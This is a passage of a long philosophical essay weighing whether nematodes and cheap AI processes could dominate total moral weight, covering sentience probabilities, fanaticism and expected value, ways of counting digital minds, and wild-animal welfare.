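The worm has four markers and the insects have five. A 2021 report by Birch and colleagues uses this list, and Andrews concludes that, by that report's standards, there is "substantial evidence" that nematodes are sentient. The philosopher Elizabeth Irvine instead assumes that *C. elegans* is not conscious and infers that the markers it has are not good evidence of consciousness.

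Irvine's argument assumes that worms aren't sentient, but a weaker version doesn't. The less likely we thought worm sentience was to begin with, the less we should trust the markers once we find that worms meet them. That would also weaken the case for bee sentience, which rests partly on the same markers.

The trade-off is the most disputed marker. Birch and colleagues doubted in 2021 that the worm really weighs food against harm, because one reflex may simply inhibit another. Hunger could turn down the escape response without the worm comparing anything. *What if worms were sentient?* (2023) supports this view by using the worm's wiring diagram to trace a trade-off between food and an unpleasant smell to two sensory neurons and three others that connect them to the neurons controlling movement. Similar circuits exist in the human spinal cord and retina, which are neither necessary nor sufficient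 for experience, so the paper concludes that trade-offs can't be used to test for experience in worms.

This is a strong reason not to treat the worm's trade-off as evidence of feeling. It isn't evidence that the worm feels nothing, since the rest of its nervous system might produce feelings that play no part in this behaviour. It also doesn't show that the bees' trade-off is equally simple, because the bees relied on what they had learned about colours or positions.

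In the 2024 book *The Edge of Sentience*, Birch lists nematodes as a priority for investigation rather than as sentience candidates, meaning that they don't meet the standard for candidates but might after more research. A 2023 review by Becerra, Calixto and Orio, which Grilo summarises, helps to explain why. They found good evidence that *C. elegans* has distinct overall states, such as sleep, and combines information from several senses. But they could not say whether it has selective attention, and its goals seem to depend on what is immediately around it. We also know much less about what would help or harm nematodes than we do for bees, so precautions for nematodes would be harder to design.

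### The dispute over 6.8%

Rethink Priorities' figure of 6.8% for the chance that a nematode is sentient depends heavily on how Duffy, who worked on the project, interpreted the phrase "probably not sentient". Duffy took it to mean a probability of 10 to 35%, and later called this an "off-the-cuff" judgement. The other people whose views went into the figure gave less than 1% or less than 2%, and evidence about the worm's traits hardly changed their estimates. Duffy now favours a number below 6.8%.

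Grilo thinks the true figure is higher, citing the evidence Andrews lists. Grilo also asks why the project's method should apply to silkworms, which it gave an 8.2% probability of sentience, but not to nematodes. Duffy answers that Fischer, who led the work, regarded adult insects as the edge cases and included juveniles such as silkworms only to see what the model would imply. That limit is reasonable, but it means the published estimates for silkworms are also less reliable than they look.

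Critics had complained that the method guarantees high values for simple animals. Fischer replied with an imaginary calculation in which a nematode has a 0.5% chance of being sentient and is graded "likely yes" on five traits out of 80. Each such grade counts as a probability of 0.875, so the expected welfare range is

0.005 × 0.875 × 5/80 ≈ 0.00027

Fischer did not consider this particularly high. But by Grilo's count there are about 60 billion nematodes per human, so it would give nematodes a total capacity for welfare 16 million times humanity's. With the other inputs unchanged, the two totals would be equal only if the chance that nematodes are sentient fell to about one in 3 billion.

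Fischer's better reply is that the method was meant only for animals whose sentience is plausible enough, which excludes nematodes. If so, we have no good estimate for nematodes, which is different from having a good estimate of zero. People who go by expected value still need a number. The next table shows, for each chance of sentience, how low a sentient nematode's welfare range must be to keep nematodes from exceeding humanity's total capacity for welfare.

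| Chance that nematodes are sentient | Welfare range needed, as a fraction of a human's |
|---|---|
| 6.8% | 1 in 4 billion |
| 1% | 1 in 600 million |
| 0.1% | 1 in 60 million |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 60,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 60 |

The dispute over the 6.8% chance of sentience matters most to someone who thinks that a sentient animal's welfare range is proportional to its neuron count. On that view, nematodes would have 11 times humanity's total capacity for welfare if their chance of sentience is 6.8%, but slightly less than humanity's if it is 0.5%.

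### From Pascal's mugging to Pascal's bugging

Duffy also rejects the idea that we must act on a very small chance just because the stakes are large. Duffy thinks the probability that nematodes feel anything is so close to zero that acting on it would mean falling for *Pascal's mugging*, a thought experiment named by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky.

In Sebo's version, a stranger asks you for $10 and promises to give you $20 tomorrow. You refuse because you think the chance of getting the money is below one half. The stranger then promises more and more. You find each promise harder to believe, but if the sum grows faster than the probability falls, paying eventually has the higher expected value. Paying still seems absurd, since you will almost certainly lose your $10.

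Pascal's bugging applies the same arithmetic to huge populations of beings that are very unlikely to be sentient. Sebo thinks the real test is beings whose chance of sentience might be as low as one in 100 million, rather than animals with a 10% chance. He considers nematodes good candidates because their chance is very low but not zero and there are so many of them.

Pascal's bugging is harder to dismiss than Pascal's mugging because the number of nematodes is estimated from soil samples, while a mugger can name any sum and has a motive to lie. Since nobody can inflate the number of nematodes at will, they would stop mattering most if their sentience were unlikely enough. At a chance below one in 60 billion, nematodes would not outweigh humans even if a sentient nematode had the full human welfare range.

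Sebo imagines choosing between some future mammals, a quintillion times as many insects, and a septillion times as many microbes. Depending on how likely each is to feel anything, we might have to choose the microbes. So someone who puts nematodes first because of their numbers may have to favor even smaller organisms that are less likely to feel anything.

### Why large numbers don't reduce the risk

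Large numbers often make results predictable. If a million drivers each have an independent one-in-1,000 chance of crashing, there will almost certainly be about 1,000 crashes, and a device that prevents half of them will prevent about 500. Nematodes are different because they are built alike, so probably either nearly all of them can feel or nearly none can. If the chance that they can feel is 1%, helping a trillion nematodes has a 99% chance of helping almost none that feel and a 1% chance of helping nearly a trillion that do, rather than reliably helping 10 billion.

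This weakens the common defence that following expected value gives good results in the long run. Someone who faces the same gamble many times, with independent results, will probably end up with an average close to the expected value. The philosopher Bradley Monton objects that we live only once and face too few gambles for this to work. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* replies that how well the world goes depends on the choices of countless people, so even long shots will eventually succeed if everyone takes them.

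That reply doesn't help if everyone takes the same long shot. If a thousand donors each back a different project with an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.996%. If they all try to help nematodes, and there is a 1% chance that nematodes can feel, the chance that any donor helps an animal that can feel is still at most 1%. The long-run defence can justify helping nematodes only as one of many unrelated gambles.

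### The case for fanaticism

Wilkinson also defends fanaticism with arguments that don't assume we should maximise expected value. Fanaticism is the view that, for any certain benefit and any chance above zero, that chance of a large enough benefit would be better. For example, $2,000 could pay for bed nets that are certain to save one life, or for research into an exotic kind of computing, with a tiny chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible in the distant future. According to fanaticism, the research is better.

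One argument proceeds by small steps. A 99.9999% chance of saving ten billion lives seems better than saving one life for certain. A very slightly smaller chance of saving vastly more lives seems better still. If every such trade is an improvement, about 14 million of them reduce the chance to one in a million, and further trades can make it as small as we like. To reject this argument, we have to say that at some point no number of extra lives can make up for a tiny loss of probability. Wilkinson accepts that some people may find this easier to believe than fanaticism.

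Rejecting fanaticism also leads to a dilemma. Suppose that saving one life for certain is better than a one-in-a-million chance of any benefit, however large. Suppose also that a large enough benefit at those odds is better than a certain benefit worth a thousandth of a life. If we make both benefits in the second comparison a thousand times larger, the certain one is worth a whole life and becomes the better option, so changing only the scale reverses the ranking.

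We could avoid this by holding that a certain benefit, however small, is better than a one-in-a-million chance of any benefit, however large. But then there must be two nearly identical probabilities, somewhere between one in a million and certainty, where a trivial benefit at the higher probability is better than an astronomical benefit at the lower one. Wilkinson finds both options more absurd than fanaticism.

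The last argument involves our uncertainty about how much good or bad there was in events that nobody can change, such as those in ancient Egypt. If that uncertainty is spread widely enough, saving one life barely changes the probability that the whole of history reaches any given level of value. A gamble with a small chance of an enormous benefit can raise that probability more, at every level. It is then hard to deny that the gamble is better. So people who reject fanaticism have to let their choice depend on how uncertain they are about ancient Egypt. They may even know that they would stop preferring the gamble if they learned what happened there, whatever it was.

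This argument is hard to apply to nematodes because it requires the uncertainty about the past to be independent of the gamble. If today's nematodes can feel, those of ancient Egypt probably could too, so anyone using the argument has to rely on uncertainty about other things.

Someone can put nematodes first without accepting fanaticism, which is a claim about every probability above zero, even one in 10^100. They only need to take nematodes' actual chance of sentience seriously. Someone who rejects fanaticism still has to explain why the probability cut-off should be high enough to exclude nematodes.

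### The case for ignoring tiny chances

The main reason to ignore tiny chances is that acting on them seems reckless. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) imagines a choice between a happy life of 100 years and a gamble that gives a one-in-10^100 chance of something better and otherwise kills you instantly. Most people would take the 100 years, however good the prize.

The philosopher Nick Smith offers a more practical reason. People have limited time and can't work out every probability exactly, so decision rules must allow some margin of error. Everyone agrees that we may ignore outcomes with no chance of happening, so Smith argues that we may also ignore outcomes whose chance is within that margin of zero. Wilkinson objects that a rule with a cut-off at one in a million would need its own margin of error, which would let us ignore chances of two in a million, then three, and eventually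 everything. Smith's argument still fairly describes how busy people have to think, but it doesn't establish where the cut-off should be.

Tarsney points out that many supposed long shots are small changes in the chances of outcomes that are already fairly likely. Suppose your preferred candidate has a 50% chance of winning and your vote raises it very slightly. Both results are quite likely whatever you do, so a rule of ignoring unlikely outcomes doesn't rule out voting. The rule fits nematodes better, because a sceptic thinks they are unlikely to feel anything. Someone could therefore follow it to ignore nematodes and still have a reason to vote.

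The result also depends on how we group the possibilities. Suppose ten kinds of tiny animal each have an independent 0.5% chance of being sentient. If we ignore every chance below 1%, we can dismiss each kind, although the chance that at least one is sentient is 4.9%. A defender of the rule has to say whether to consider the animals separately or together, and why.

Tarsney rejects the view that we are always required to limit the weight of small chances. In its general form, that view conflicts with three plausible principles, including that our preferences should not run in a circle. But he doesn't think people who dislike fanaticism have to accept it. He recommends a middle position on which we may leave some options unranked. Someone might then be allowed to help people instead of nematodes without having to believe that this is the better choice.

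### Wanting to make a difference

Some people avoid long shots because they don't want to waste their efforts. If nematodes are unlikely to be sentient, a donor who tries to help them will probably achieve nothing, whereas a donor who buys bed nets can expect to save lives. In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) call this attitude difference-making risk aversion, meaning an aversion to risk in how much good we do ourselves rather than in how well the world goes.

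They argue that this attitude is not purely benevolent. In a slightly simplified version of their example, the value of the world depends on a coin toss and on what you do:

| Your choice | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Option A | 20 | 10 |
| Option B | 10 | 21 |

If a fair coin lands heads, the world starts with a value of 10, and if it lands tails, the world starts with 0. Option A adds 10 either way. Option B adds nothing on heads and 21 on tails, so someone with a strong enough aversion to making no difference will choose A. But the world ends up with an even chance of 10 or 20 under A and an even chance of 10 or 21 under B, so anyone who cared only about how well the world goes would choose B.

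The same attitude can defeat a group's aims. Suppose two people can each save two lives for certain while causing harm equal to a tenth of a life. Or each can take a gamble that saves either four lives or none, with the gambles linked so that exactly one succeeds. Together they do 3.8 lives' worth of good if both play safe, but are certain to save four lives if both gamble. This problem doesn't arise among people who all bet on nematodes, because their gambles succeed or fail together.

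The coin example is more relevant. If nematodes can feel and their lives are mostly bad, the world is far worse than if they felt nothing, and helping them would improve it in the case where it is worst. The riskiness of helping nematodes therefore doesn't settle whom to help, because someone averse to terrible outcomes for the world has a reason to favour nematodes, while someone averse to making no difference has a reason to favour humans.

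### Is 1% a tiny chance?

Arguments for ignoring small chances are most convincing when the chance is around one in 10^100. The suggested chances that nematodes feel anything, such as 0.5%, 1% or 6.8%, are far higher. Wilkinson cites experiments in which many people considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk, and in which people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. Wilkinson thinks this is clearly foolish and describes 1% as "not so low".

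Even a 0.1% chance is too high to ignore in many settings. Suppose a new food additive had a 0.1% chance of killing everyone who eats it. It would kill either all of them or none, just as either all nematodes are sentient or none are. No sensible regulator would approve the additive just because it was 99.9% likely to be harmless.

Toxicologists, however, could base their estimate on tests with a known track record, while estimates for nematodes are closer to impressions. Still, being unsure whether the chance is 1% or one in a billion doesn't bring the overall probability down to one in a billion. Someone who gives 90% credence to one in a billion and 10% to 1% ends up with a probability of about 0.1%. To get down to one in a billion, we would have to be almost certain of a theory of consciousness that rules nematodes out, and no current theory justifies that much confidence.

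A more promising approach is to accept a chance of around 1% that nematodes are sentient and argue that, if they are, they feel extremely little. Nematodes may be sentient only on theories on which very simple processes are enough for feeling, and such feelings might be very faint. Grilo similarly argues that even a minute volume of empty space could have more than a 1% chance of being sentient if sentience is defined broadly enough, but that the broader the definition, the less welfare we should expect a sentient thing to have.

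If nematodes had a 1% chance of being sentient, humans would still have the greater total capacity for welfare as long as a sentient nematode's welfare range were below one 600-millionth of a human's. That is less than the ratio of a nematode's neurons to a human's would suggest. Grilo is much more uncertain about how much a sentient nematode would feel than about whether nematodes are sentient, and considers research on the first question a much higher priority.

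## Whether cheap AI processes could be the largest population of small minds

Unlike the number of nematodes in the soil, the number of AI processes is something people choose. A company that wants to run twice as many can buy twice as many chips or make each program half the size. If such processes can feel anything, they might one day be the largest population of small minds. The size of that population would depend on what people built and on what we count as one individual.

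### Copies made to order

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) start from the fact that software is easy to copy. Once someone has built one digital mind, each copy costs only the hardware it runs on and is fully developed from the start. As long as a copy earns more than its hardware costs, its owner has a reason to make another. A digital population could therefore grow as much in a fraction of a human lifetime as the human population does in several centuries.

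The copies can also be identical, whereas no two nematodes are. Either all identical copies can feel or none can, so large numbers do even less to reduce the risk of helping beings that feel nothing. It is also unclear whether an identical copy adds moral weight. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether it is a new individual or the same one running twice. Bostrom's earlier view, that splitting a brain's wires lengthwise creates two minds, suggests that each copy counts.

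If identical experiences count only once, a large population of very small processes may contain few experiences that count separately. Suppose a program's experience at any moment depends only on its internal state, which fits into 10 bits. The program has 1,024 possible states, so a trillion such programs could have at most 1,024 different momentary experiences between them. With 100 bits, there are about 10^30 possible states, so the limit hardly matters.

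### What counts as one individual

Unlike nematodes, AI systems have no obvious boundary between one individual and the next. *Laying Some Cause-Prioritization Groundwork for Digital Minds* (Birnbaum, 2026) points out that the number of digital minds depends on whether moral status belongs to something like a continuous character or to the hardware that runs it.

Because of how language models work, there are several ways to count the possible minds. A company trains a model once and loads copies of it onto many groups of chips. Each copy handles thousands of conversations at the same time, using the same stored numbers for all of them and keeping a separate record of each. It writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

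*Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by the AI hardware research group Epoch AI, can be used to put numbers on these answers. Epoch estimated how much text all of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips at the end of 2025 could produce if they ran one large open model, Kimi K2.6. These 3.4 million chips had about 40% of the world's AI computing power. Epoch estimated that they could write 20 billion tokens a second in answer to short requests, but only 500 million if each request came with 128,000 tokens to read. It assumed that every user wants at least 35 tokens a second, so dividing either total by 35 gives the largest number of conversations the chips could serve at once.

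| What counts as one | Number at one moment, on the same chips |
|---|---|
| The model | 1 |
| A running copy on one rack of 72 chips | 48,000 |
| A conversation, with long texts to read | up to 14 million |
| A conversation, with short requests | up to 570 million |
| A single arithmetic operation | about 2 × 10^13 |

The last row counts the operations the chips complete in one clock tick, assuming they work at full speed with two billion ticks a second. Another way to count is to treat each user's assistant as one individual, because it remembers that user. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* puts OpenAI's users at around a billion, so OpenAI alone would have about a billion such individuals, most of them inactive at any moment.

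The count therefore ranges from one to 20 trillion, even though the machines are doing the same thing in every case. Even if the count is 20 trillion, soil nematodes are 20 million times as numerous.

Newer chips don't close that gap. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many agents could run at once on the AI chips projected for 2025 through 2027, counting each continuously running session as one agent. With an efficient model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, those chips could run about 1.9 billion agents, or one for every four people. With the most capable models, they could match the working hours of 140 to 700 million full-time employees. A continuous session runs for about four times as many hours as an employee works, so that is 33 to 170 million sessions.

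Dividing a conversation into shorter episodes would increase the number of beings that exist over time, but not the number alive at once. If every token were a separate being that lived for a thirty-fifth of a second, there would still be only one being per conversation at any moment. Epoch's short requests produce 1,000 tokens each, so the chips could complete 20 million requests a second, or about 6 × 10^14 a year.

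This turnover makes no difference to total welfare if all that matters is how much time is lived and how well. But Shulman and Bostrom mention that death might be bad in itself, not only because of the life it cuts off. In that case, owners who keep deleting minds and replacing them with newer ones would cause more of this harm per year of life.

### Dividing a fixed amount of computing

All these individuals share the same chips, so making more of them means making each one smaller. Suppose the chips can do *C* operations per second and each mind uses *c* of them. There are then *C*/*c* minds. Let *h* be the number of operations per second in a human brain, and suppose that weight follows the same kind of rule as the neuron formula, with operations in place of neurons:

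weight of each mind = (*c*/*h*)^*a*

Multiplying this by the number of minds gives the total weight, measured in humans:

total = (*C*/*c*) × (*c*/*h*)^*a* = (*C*/*h*^*a*) × *c*^(*a*−1)

Because *h* is fixed, the total is proportional to *C* × *c*^(*a*−1). If *a* is below 1, *c*^(*a*−1) grows as minds get smaller, so the smallest minds give the greatest total. If *a* is above 1, the largest minds do. If *a* is exactly 1, size makes no difference.

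Halving every mind therefore has the same effect on total moral weight as splitting a brain in two. The total rises by 41% with an exponent of 0.5 and falls by half with an exponent of 2.

Recent data give a rough value for *C*. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, an Epoch AI article, estimates that the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 20 million H100s, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. An H100 can do about 2 × 10^15 operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so together the chips could do about 4 × 10^22. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold over a year. At that rate, the total would reach about 10^23 by the end of 2026.

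In *Increasing the welfare of soil animals will remain much more cost-effective*, Grilo (2025) assumes that a human brain does 10^15 operations a second. On that assumption, the world's AI chips do as many operations as 100 million human brains, about an eightieth of humanity. The next table divides this capacity into minds of different sizes and gives their total moral weight in human equivalents.

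| Operations per second in each mind | Number of minds | Total if *a* = 0.5 | Total if *a* = 1 | Total if *a* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^3 | 10^20 | 10^14 | 10^8 | 0.0001 |
| 10^6 | 10^17 | 3 × 10^12 | 10^8 | 0.1 |
| 10^12 | 10^11 | 3 × 10^9 | 10^8 | 10^5 |
| 10^15 (a human brain) | 10^8 | 10^8 | 10^8 | 10^8 |
| 10^23 (all the chips) | 1 | 10^4 | 10^8 | 10^16 |

With an exponent of 0.5, AI minds would outweigh the 8 billion people alive only if each used less than about 1.6 × 10^11 operations a second. Today's chatbots use far more. If Epoch's chips served 570 million conversations at full speed, each conversation would use about a fourteenth as many operations as Grilo assigns to a human brain, so it would not be a small mind in computing terms. Few companies now have any reason to run truly small AI processes in such numbers.

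### Why the smallest size that counts matters so much

If the exponent *a* is below 1, dividing the same computing power into smaller processes always raises the total moral weight, so the total is limited only by how small a process can be and still feel anything. With an exponent of 0.5 and a minimum of 10^12 operations a second, AI could have at most the weight of 3 billion humans, fewer than are alive now. With a minimum of 10^3, it could have the weight of up to 10^14 humans, more than 12,000 times that of humanity. Making the minimum *k* times smaller makes the greatest possible total *k*^(1−*a*) times larger.

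A low minimum for sentience can affect the result even if it is unlikely. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the minimum is 10^12 and a 1% chance that it is 10^3. Filling the chips with minds of 10^12, which are large enough in both cases, gives 3 × 10^9 sentient minds. Filling them with the smallest processes gives a 1% chance of 10^14, or 10^12 in expectation, which is about 300 times more. Anyone who goes by expected value would therefore choose processes that almost certainly feel nothing, much as in the dispute about fanaticism.

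However, smaller processes may be less likely to be sentient. If the probability of sentience is proportional to the square root of size, the exponent relating expected moral weight to size rises by 0.5. An exponent of 0.5 would then become 1, so small minds would lose their advantage.

In a 2014 paper, Brian Tomasik argued that reinforcement-learning agents, which are some of the simplest candidates, have a very small but nonzero moral importance. Such an agent is a program that tries out actions, receives a number as a reward or penalty, and adjusts itself to get more reward. Tomasik stressed the parallels with how animal brains learn from reward and punishment. He argued that these programs plausibly have a little sentience if sentience comes in degrees, and that even someone who thinks a system is either conscious or not should allow some chance that they are conscious. He did not think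 they were a top priority at the time, but expected them to matter more as their use spread in industry, robots and video games.

That fits his care-based account, on which even a chip's branch predictor might have some moral weight. It is less persuasive to someone who thinks sentience is a further fact, because a program can raise or lower a number without anything feeling good or bad. The parallel with animals also covers only one part of what their brains do.

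Such programs can need very little computation. A learner that chooses among a few moves might need only 1,000 operations a second, the smallest size in the table, but it also has to store what it has learned. The chips in Epoch's example could do the arithmetic for about 2 × 10^19 such learners. But they have about 8 × 10^17 bytes of fast memory, which is enough for only 8 × 10^15 learners if each needs 100 bytes. Memory therefore cuts the possible population about 2,000-fold, to one learner for every 55,000 soil nematodes. Slower storage could hold more learners but could not send their data to the chips fast enough to run them all at once.

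Some theories of consciousness might set no useful minimum size for a conscious system. Shulman and Bostrom note that many theories precise enough to apply to computers seem to allow extremely small programs to qualify. We could take this as evidence that very small programs are conscious or that the theories leave something out. The philosopher Elizabeth Irvine reasons in the second way about nematodes. The argument is stronger for programs, because a programmer can write a tiny one just to meet a theory's conditions.

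Counting the parts of a large model as small minds would make the AI population enormous already, but it would put AI ahead of human brains only if the parts of a computer count for more than the parts of a brain. On Grilo's figure, all human brains together do 8 × 10^24 operations a second, 80 times as many as the world's AI chips, so brains are ahead if every operation counts equally.

### Many tiny minds or a few giant ones

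Shulman and Bostrom reach the same result in words. If welfare grows more slowly than the resources a mind needs, vast numbers of tiny minds produce the most welfare, and minimal digital minds would take precedence over insects and humans. If welfare grows faster, it is best to put all the resources into a few giant minds.

Shulman and Bostrom think it would be a suspicious coincidence if minds of human size were the best. But weight need not follow a single exponent. It might rise steeply with size at first, as a mind acquires the basic parts that feeling requires, and more slowly after that. The best size would then be where the exponent falls below 1. That could be near the human level, but we would need a reason to expect it there. They allow that a theory that bases well-being on human experience or human nature could provide one. Even then, a human brain would not be the most efficient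 design, because much of the cortex handles detailed vision, and blind people are no less aware than anyone else.

A single digital mind could also have much stronger claims than a human. Shulman and Bostrom call a being a *super-beneficiary* if it is superhumanly good at turning resources into well-being, and a *super-patient* if it has a higher moral status than humans. A super-patient's pain would count for more than an equally strong human pain, as on Kagan's hierarchical view. A super-beneficiary could have a stronger claim to resources even with the same moral status as a human, because it would gain more well-being from them.

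One way to become a super-beneficiary is to think faster. A digital mind might live through thousands of years of experience in one calendar year. But running a mind twice as fast takes about twice as much hardware, at least until speeds approach technical limits. The same hardware therefore produces about as much total experience whether it runs one mind at a thousand times normal speed or a thousand copies at normal speed.

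Digital minds could also have greater welfare by feeling more intense pleasure. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that evolution may have made our worst pains stronger than our best pleasures because a fire can end all of an animal's chances to reproduce within moments, while no single meal improves them nearly as much. Designers could build minds without this imbalance, which would raise welfare without using more computing. The weight of a digital mind might therefore depend far more on its design than on its size, but the formula with a single exponent doesn't account for design.

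On views that measure welfare by satisfied preferences, designers could also create welfare by building minds whose preferences are very easy to satisfy, such as Shulman and Bostrom's example of a mind that wants there to be at least fourteen stars. Such a mind may not need to feel anything to count, which removes one obstacle to counting very simple systems. But some philosophers exclude unreasonable preferences, and any rule that gives every agent's preferences equal weight could count a digital thermostat as much as a person.

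Super-beneficiaries might have a claim to nearly everything humans own. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that this conflict is easier to settle in advance than it looks. If digital minds make the world vastly richer, giving them 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01% could be almost ideal, whether judged by the interests of digital minds or of humans. They think it would be harder to keep such an agreement stable once digital minds heavily outnumber humans.

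### How likely AI systems are to feel anything

Jeff Sebo and Robert Long argue that we should give moral consideration to AI systems with at least a one-in-1,000 chance of being conscious, and that some systems will reach this threshold by 2030. They consider about a dozen features proposed as necessary for consciousness, such as a biological body or a unified sense of agency, and estimate how likely each is to be necessary and how likely AI is to have it by then.

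The threshold is easier to reach than it may seem. Suppose there are twelve such features, each with a 57% chance of being either unnecessary or present. If these chances are independent, the chance that none of the twelve rules out consciousness is just over one in 1,000. The chance is higher if the features tend to occur together, and lower if the list omits something that consciousness requires.

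A system that passes the threshold gets some consideration, but the threshold doesn't determine how much. If 1.9 billion agents each have a one-in-1,000 chance of being conscious, the expected number of conscious agents is 1.9 million. At the same odds, the expected number of conscious nematodes is 4.4 × 10^17. The threshold also limits how much small processes can dominate the total. If we ignored everything below it and the exponent were below 1, the greatest total would come from the smallest program with a one-in-1,000 chance of being conscious.

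Judgments about whether existing AI systems are conscious vary widely. The philosophers Mogensen, Saad and Butlin report that in 2023 David Chalmers suggested a 5 to 10% chance that the language models of the time were conscious, rising to at least 25% for systems of the following decade. The same year, a group of experts that included Butlin found no strong candidate among the systems that existed then. Both judgments are about models much less capable than today's.

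Rethink Priorities has since tried to make such estimates more systematic. Its Digital Consciousness Model, released in January 2026, combines many competing views of consciousness. It estimates how strongly each observable sign would support consciousness on each view, then updates a starting probability accordingly. The evidence counted against consciousness in the language models of 2024, though not decisively, and much more strongly against it in simpler systems such as the 1960s chatbot ELIZA. The evidence counted in favour of consciousness in chickens.

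This result counts against the idea that simple, low-compute AI processes could dominate total moral weight, because the processes that would be most numerous are also those with the strongest evidence against sentience. But the result doesn't cover more recent AI agents, and the final probabilities depend on the starting probability, which can't be determined from the evidence.

Mogensen and colleagues point out that traits that go together in animals might occur separately in digital minds, so a system could be conscious without being sentient, that is, without anything feeling good or bad to it. They add that few theories of what makes an experience pleasant or unpleasant are precise enough to apply to AI. The chance that an AI system is sentient must therefore be lower than the chance that it is conscious, and nobody has a good estimate of how much lower. Grilo did not expect the Digital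 Consciousness Model to change the comparison with soil animals much, because the main uncertainty, as with nematodes, is how much welfare there would be.

Forecasts of future AI welfare are much larger. Birnbaum cites a survey in which the median expert gave a 50% chance of digital minds by 2050, and a surprising number of experts thought that ten years after the first one, digital minds could have as much welfare as a trillion humans. Birnbaum cautions that people who work on the subject are more likely to think it important, and that the argument for vast numbers of digital minds is underdeveloped. If moral weight is proportional to neuron count, soil nematodes already have a similar capacity for welfare, equal to that of about 1.4 trillion humans.

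### Would soil animals still outweigh digital minds?

Grilo argues that soil animals will matter far more than digital minds for decades, at least per dollar. He assumes that a digital mind gets as much welfare from each operation as a fully healthy human does. On the best hardware of November 2023, a dollar bought 4.2 × 10^18 operations, so producing as much welfare digitally as a fully healthy human has in a year would cost about $7,500.

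Grilo compares running digital minds with a charitable fund that saves human lives. More people need more food and so more farmland, which Grilo assumed would reduce the number of soil animals and therefore their suffering. With a neuron exponent of 0.5, the fund does 530 million times as much good per dollar as running digital minds. For digital minds to catch up, the amount of computing a dollar buys would have to double 29 times, which would take 61 years if prices keep improving at their past rate.

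This ratio compares good done per dollar, not the total welfare of two populations. It depends on Grilo's guesses that soil animals have bad lives and that farmland reduces their number, and Grilo has since become very uncertain about both. At an exponent of 2, the effect on soil animals almost disappears. The fund still does about 1,100 times as much good per dollar as running digital minds, but nearly all of that good comes from the people it helps.

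Grilo guesses that using the human rate overestimates digital welfare, but for small processes it may underestimate it. Grilo applies an exponent of 0.5 to soil animals but not to AI, and this exponent gives a nematode far more weight per neuron than a human. If operations are proportional to neurons, a nematode does about 2.8 million operations a second and gets 18,900 times as much welfare from each as a human does. If AI processes of that size got as much welfare per operation as a nematode, the fund's advantage would shrink from a factor of 530 million to about 28,000. Grilo's conclusion would still hold, but computing would need only 15 doublings to catch up, which would take about 31 years from 2023, half as long as with the human rate.

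Even much smaller processes wouldn't reverse this at 2023 prices. If the exponent is 0.5 at every size, each process would have to do less than one operation every four and a half minutes to close the gap, which is too slow for it to be a serious candidate for sentience.

Operations are also a doubtful unit for measuring welfare. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains that chips usually do more operations per second when they use shorter numbers, so switching from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers roughly doubles the count. If each operation carried a fixed amount of welfare, this switch would double the welfare on a chip, even if the model's answers barely changed. Similarly, Li's figures show that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year when computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so the growth in digital welfare would depend heavily on whether we attach welfare to agents or to operations.

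Total AI capacity may grow faster than computing prices fall, because companies are also buying more chips. If moral weight is proportional to a system's size, the world's AI chips could support as much weight as 100 million humans have, and soil nematodes have about 14,000 times that amount. The ratio is the same if weight is proportional to the square root of size, provided the chips run only nematode-sized processes. If AI capacity grows 2.6-fold a year, it would match the nematodes in about ten years.

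Growth may well slow before then. Grilo cites an Epoch estimate that ordinary chips can become only 50 to 1,000 times more energy-efficient before they reach physical limits. To close the rest of the 14,000-fold gap, AI would need between 14 and 270 times as much electricity as it uses now. The gap also depends heavily on Grilo's figure for the human brain. If a brain does 10^13 operations a second, today's chips match 10 billion human brains, and nematodes are ahead by only about 140 to one.

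With an exponent of 2, AI already exceeds nematodes in total capacity, since all nematodes together equal only about 3,800 humans. Human-sized digital minds running on today's chips would together count for 100 million humans, still far less than humanity. A single mind using all the chips would count for 10^16 humans, over a million times humanity, if anything that large could be one mind and could feel. In that case, that one mind, rather than many small ones, would dominate total moral weight.

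## What dominance would imply for action

Even if soil nematodes have far more total welfare than humans, a donor with $1,000 may do more good by spending it on people. The best choice depends on how much difference a given amount of effort makes, and nobody has yet found a reliable way to improve a nematode's life.

Numbers can still matter through side effects, because farming, building and saving lives all change how people use land, and therefore how many small animals exist. If small minds dominate total moral weight, these unintended changes could matter more than what the actions were meant to achieve. Whether more small animals would be good or bad depends on whether their lives are worth living. That question matters less for choices that don't change how many animals exist, since sparing an animal pain is good whether or not its life is worth living.

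### Are small animals' lives mostly bad?

The main argument that animals' lives are bad on balance is Ng's, which starts from the fact that most animals die young. In a stable population, only one offspring per parent survives to adulthood on average (Animal Ethics 2023), so if every parent has a thousand young, 999 die early. Short lives with painful ends then vastly outnumber long ones, so suffering seems likely to outweigh enjoyment.

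This argument is based on the number of lives, but welfare also depends on how long they last. If the 999 live for an hour each and the survivor lives for two months, the survivor has more hours of life than all the others combined. Early death makes the total negative only if dying is bad enough to outweigh any good in the rest of these lives.

In *Positive wild animal welfare*, Browning and Veit (2023) argue that wild animals may well have good lives. According to Faunalytics' summary, *Wild Animals Can Live Positive Lives*, their reasons include that many predators kill quickly and that injured prey may go into shock, which dulls pain. They conclude that until researchers can measure welfare in the wild, the debate amounts to trading intuitions that can go either way. Their points about predators apply better to deer than to mites. Nobody knows whether a mite goes into anything like shock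 when a predator catches it.

Evolution might also make common kinds of suffering milder. In the corrected model that Groff and Ng published in 2019, feelings use up resources, and each animal has a limited amount to put into them. Natural selection favours the widest gap between how success feels and how failure feels. When nearly every animal fails, intense suffering uses a lot of resources because so many animals have to produce it. Each failure therefore feels less bad.

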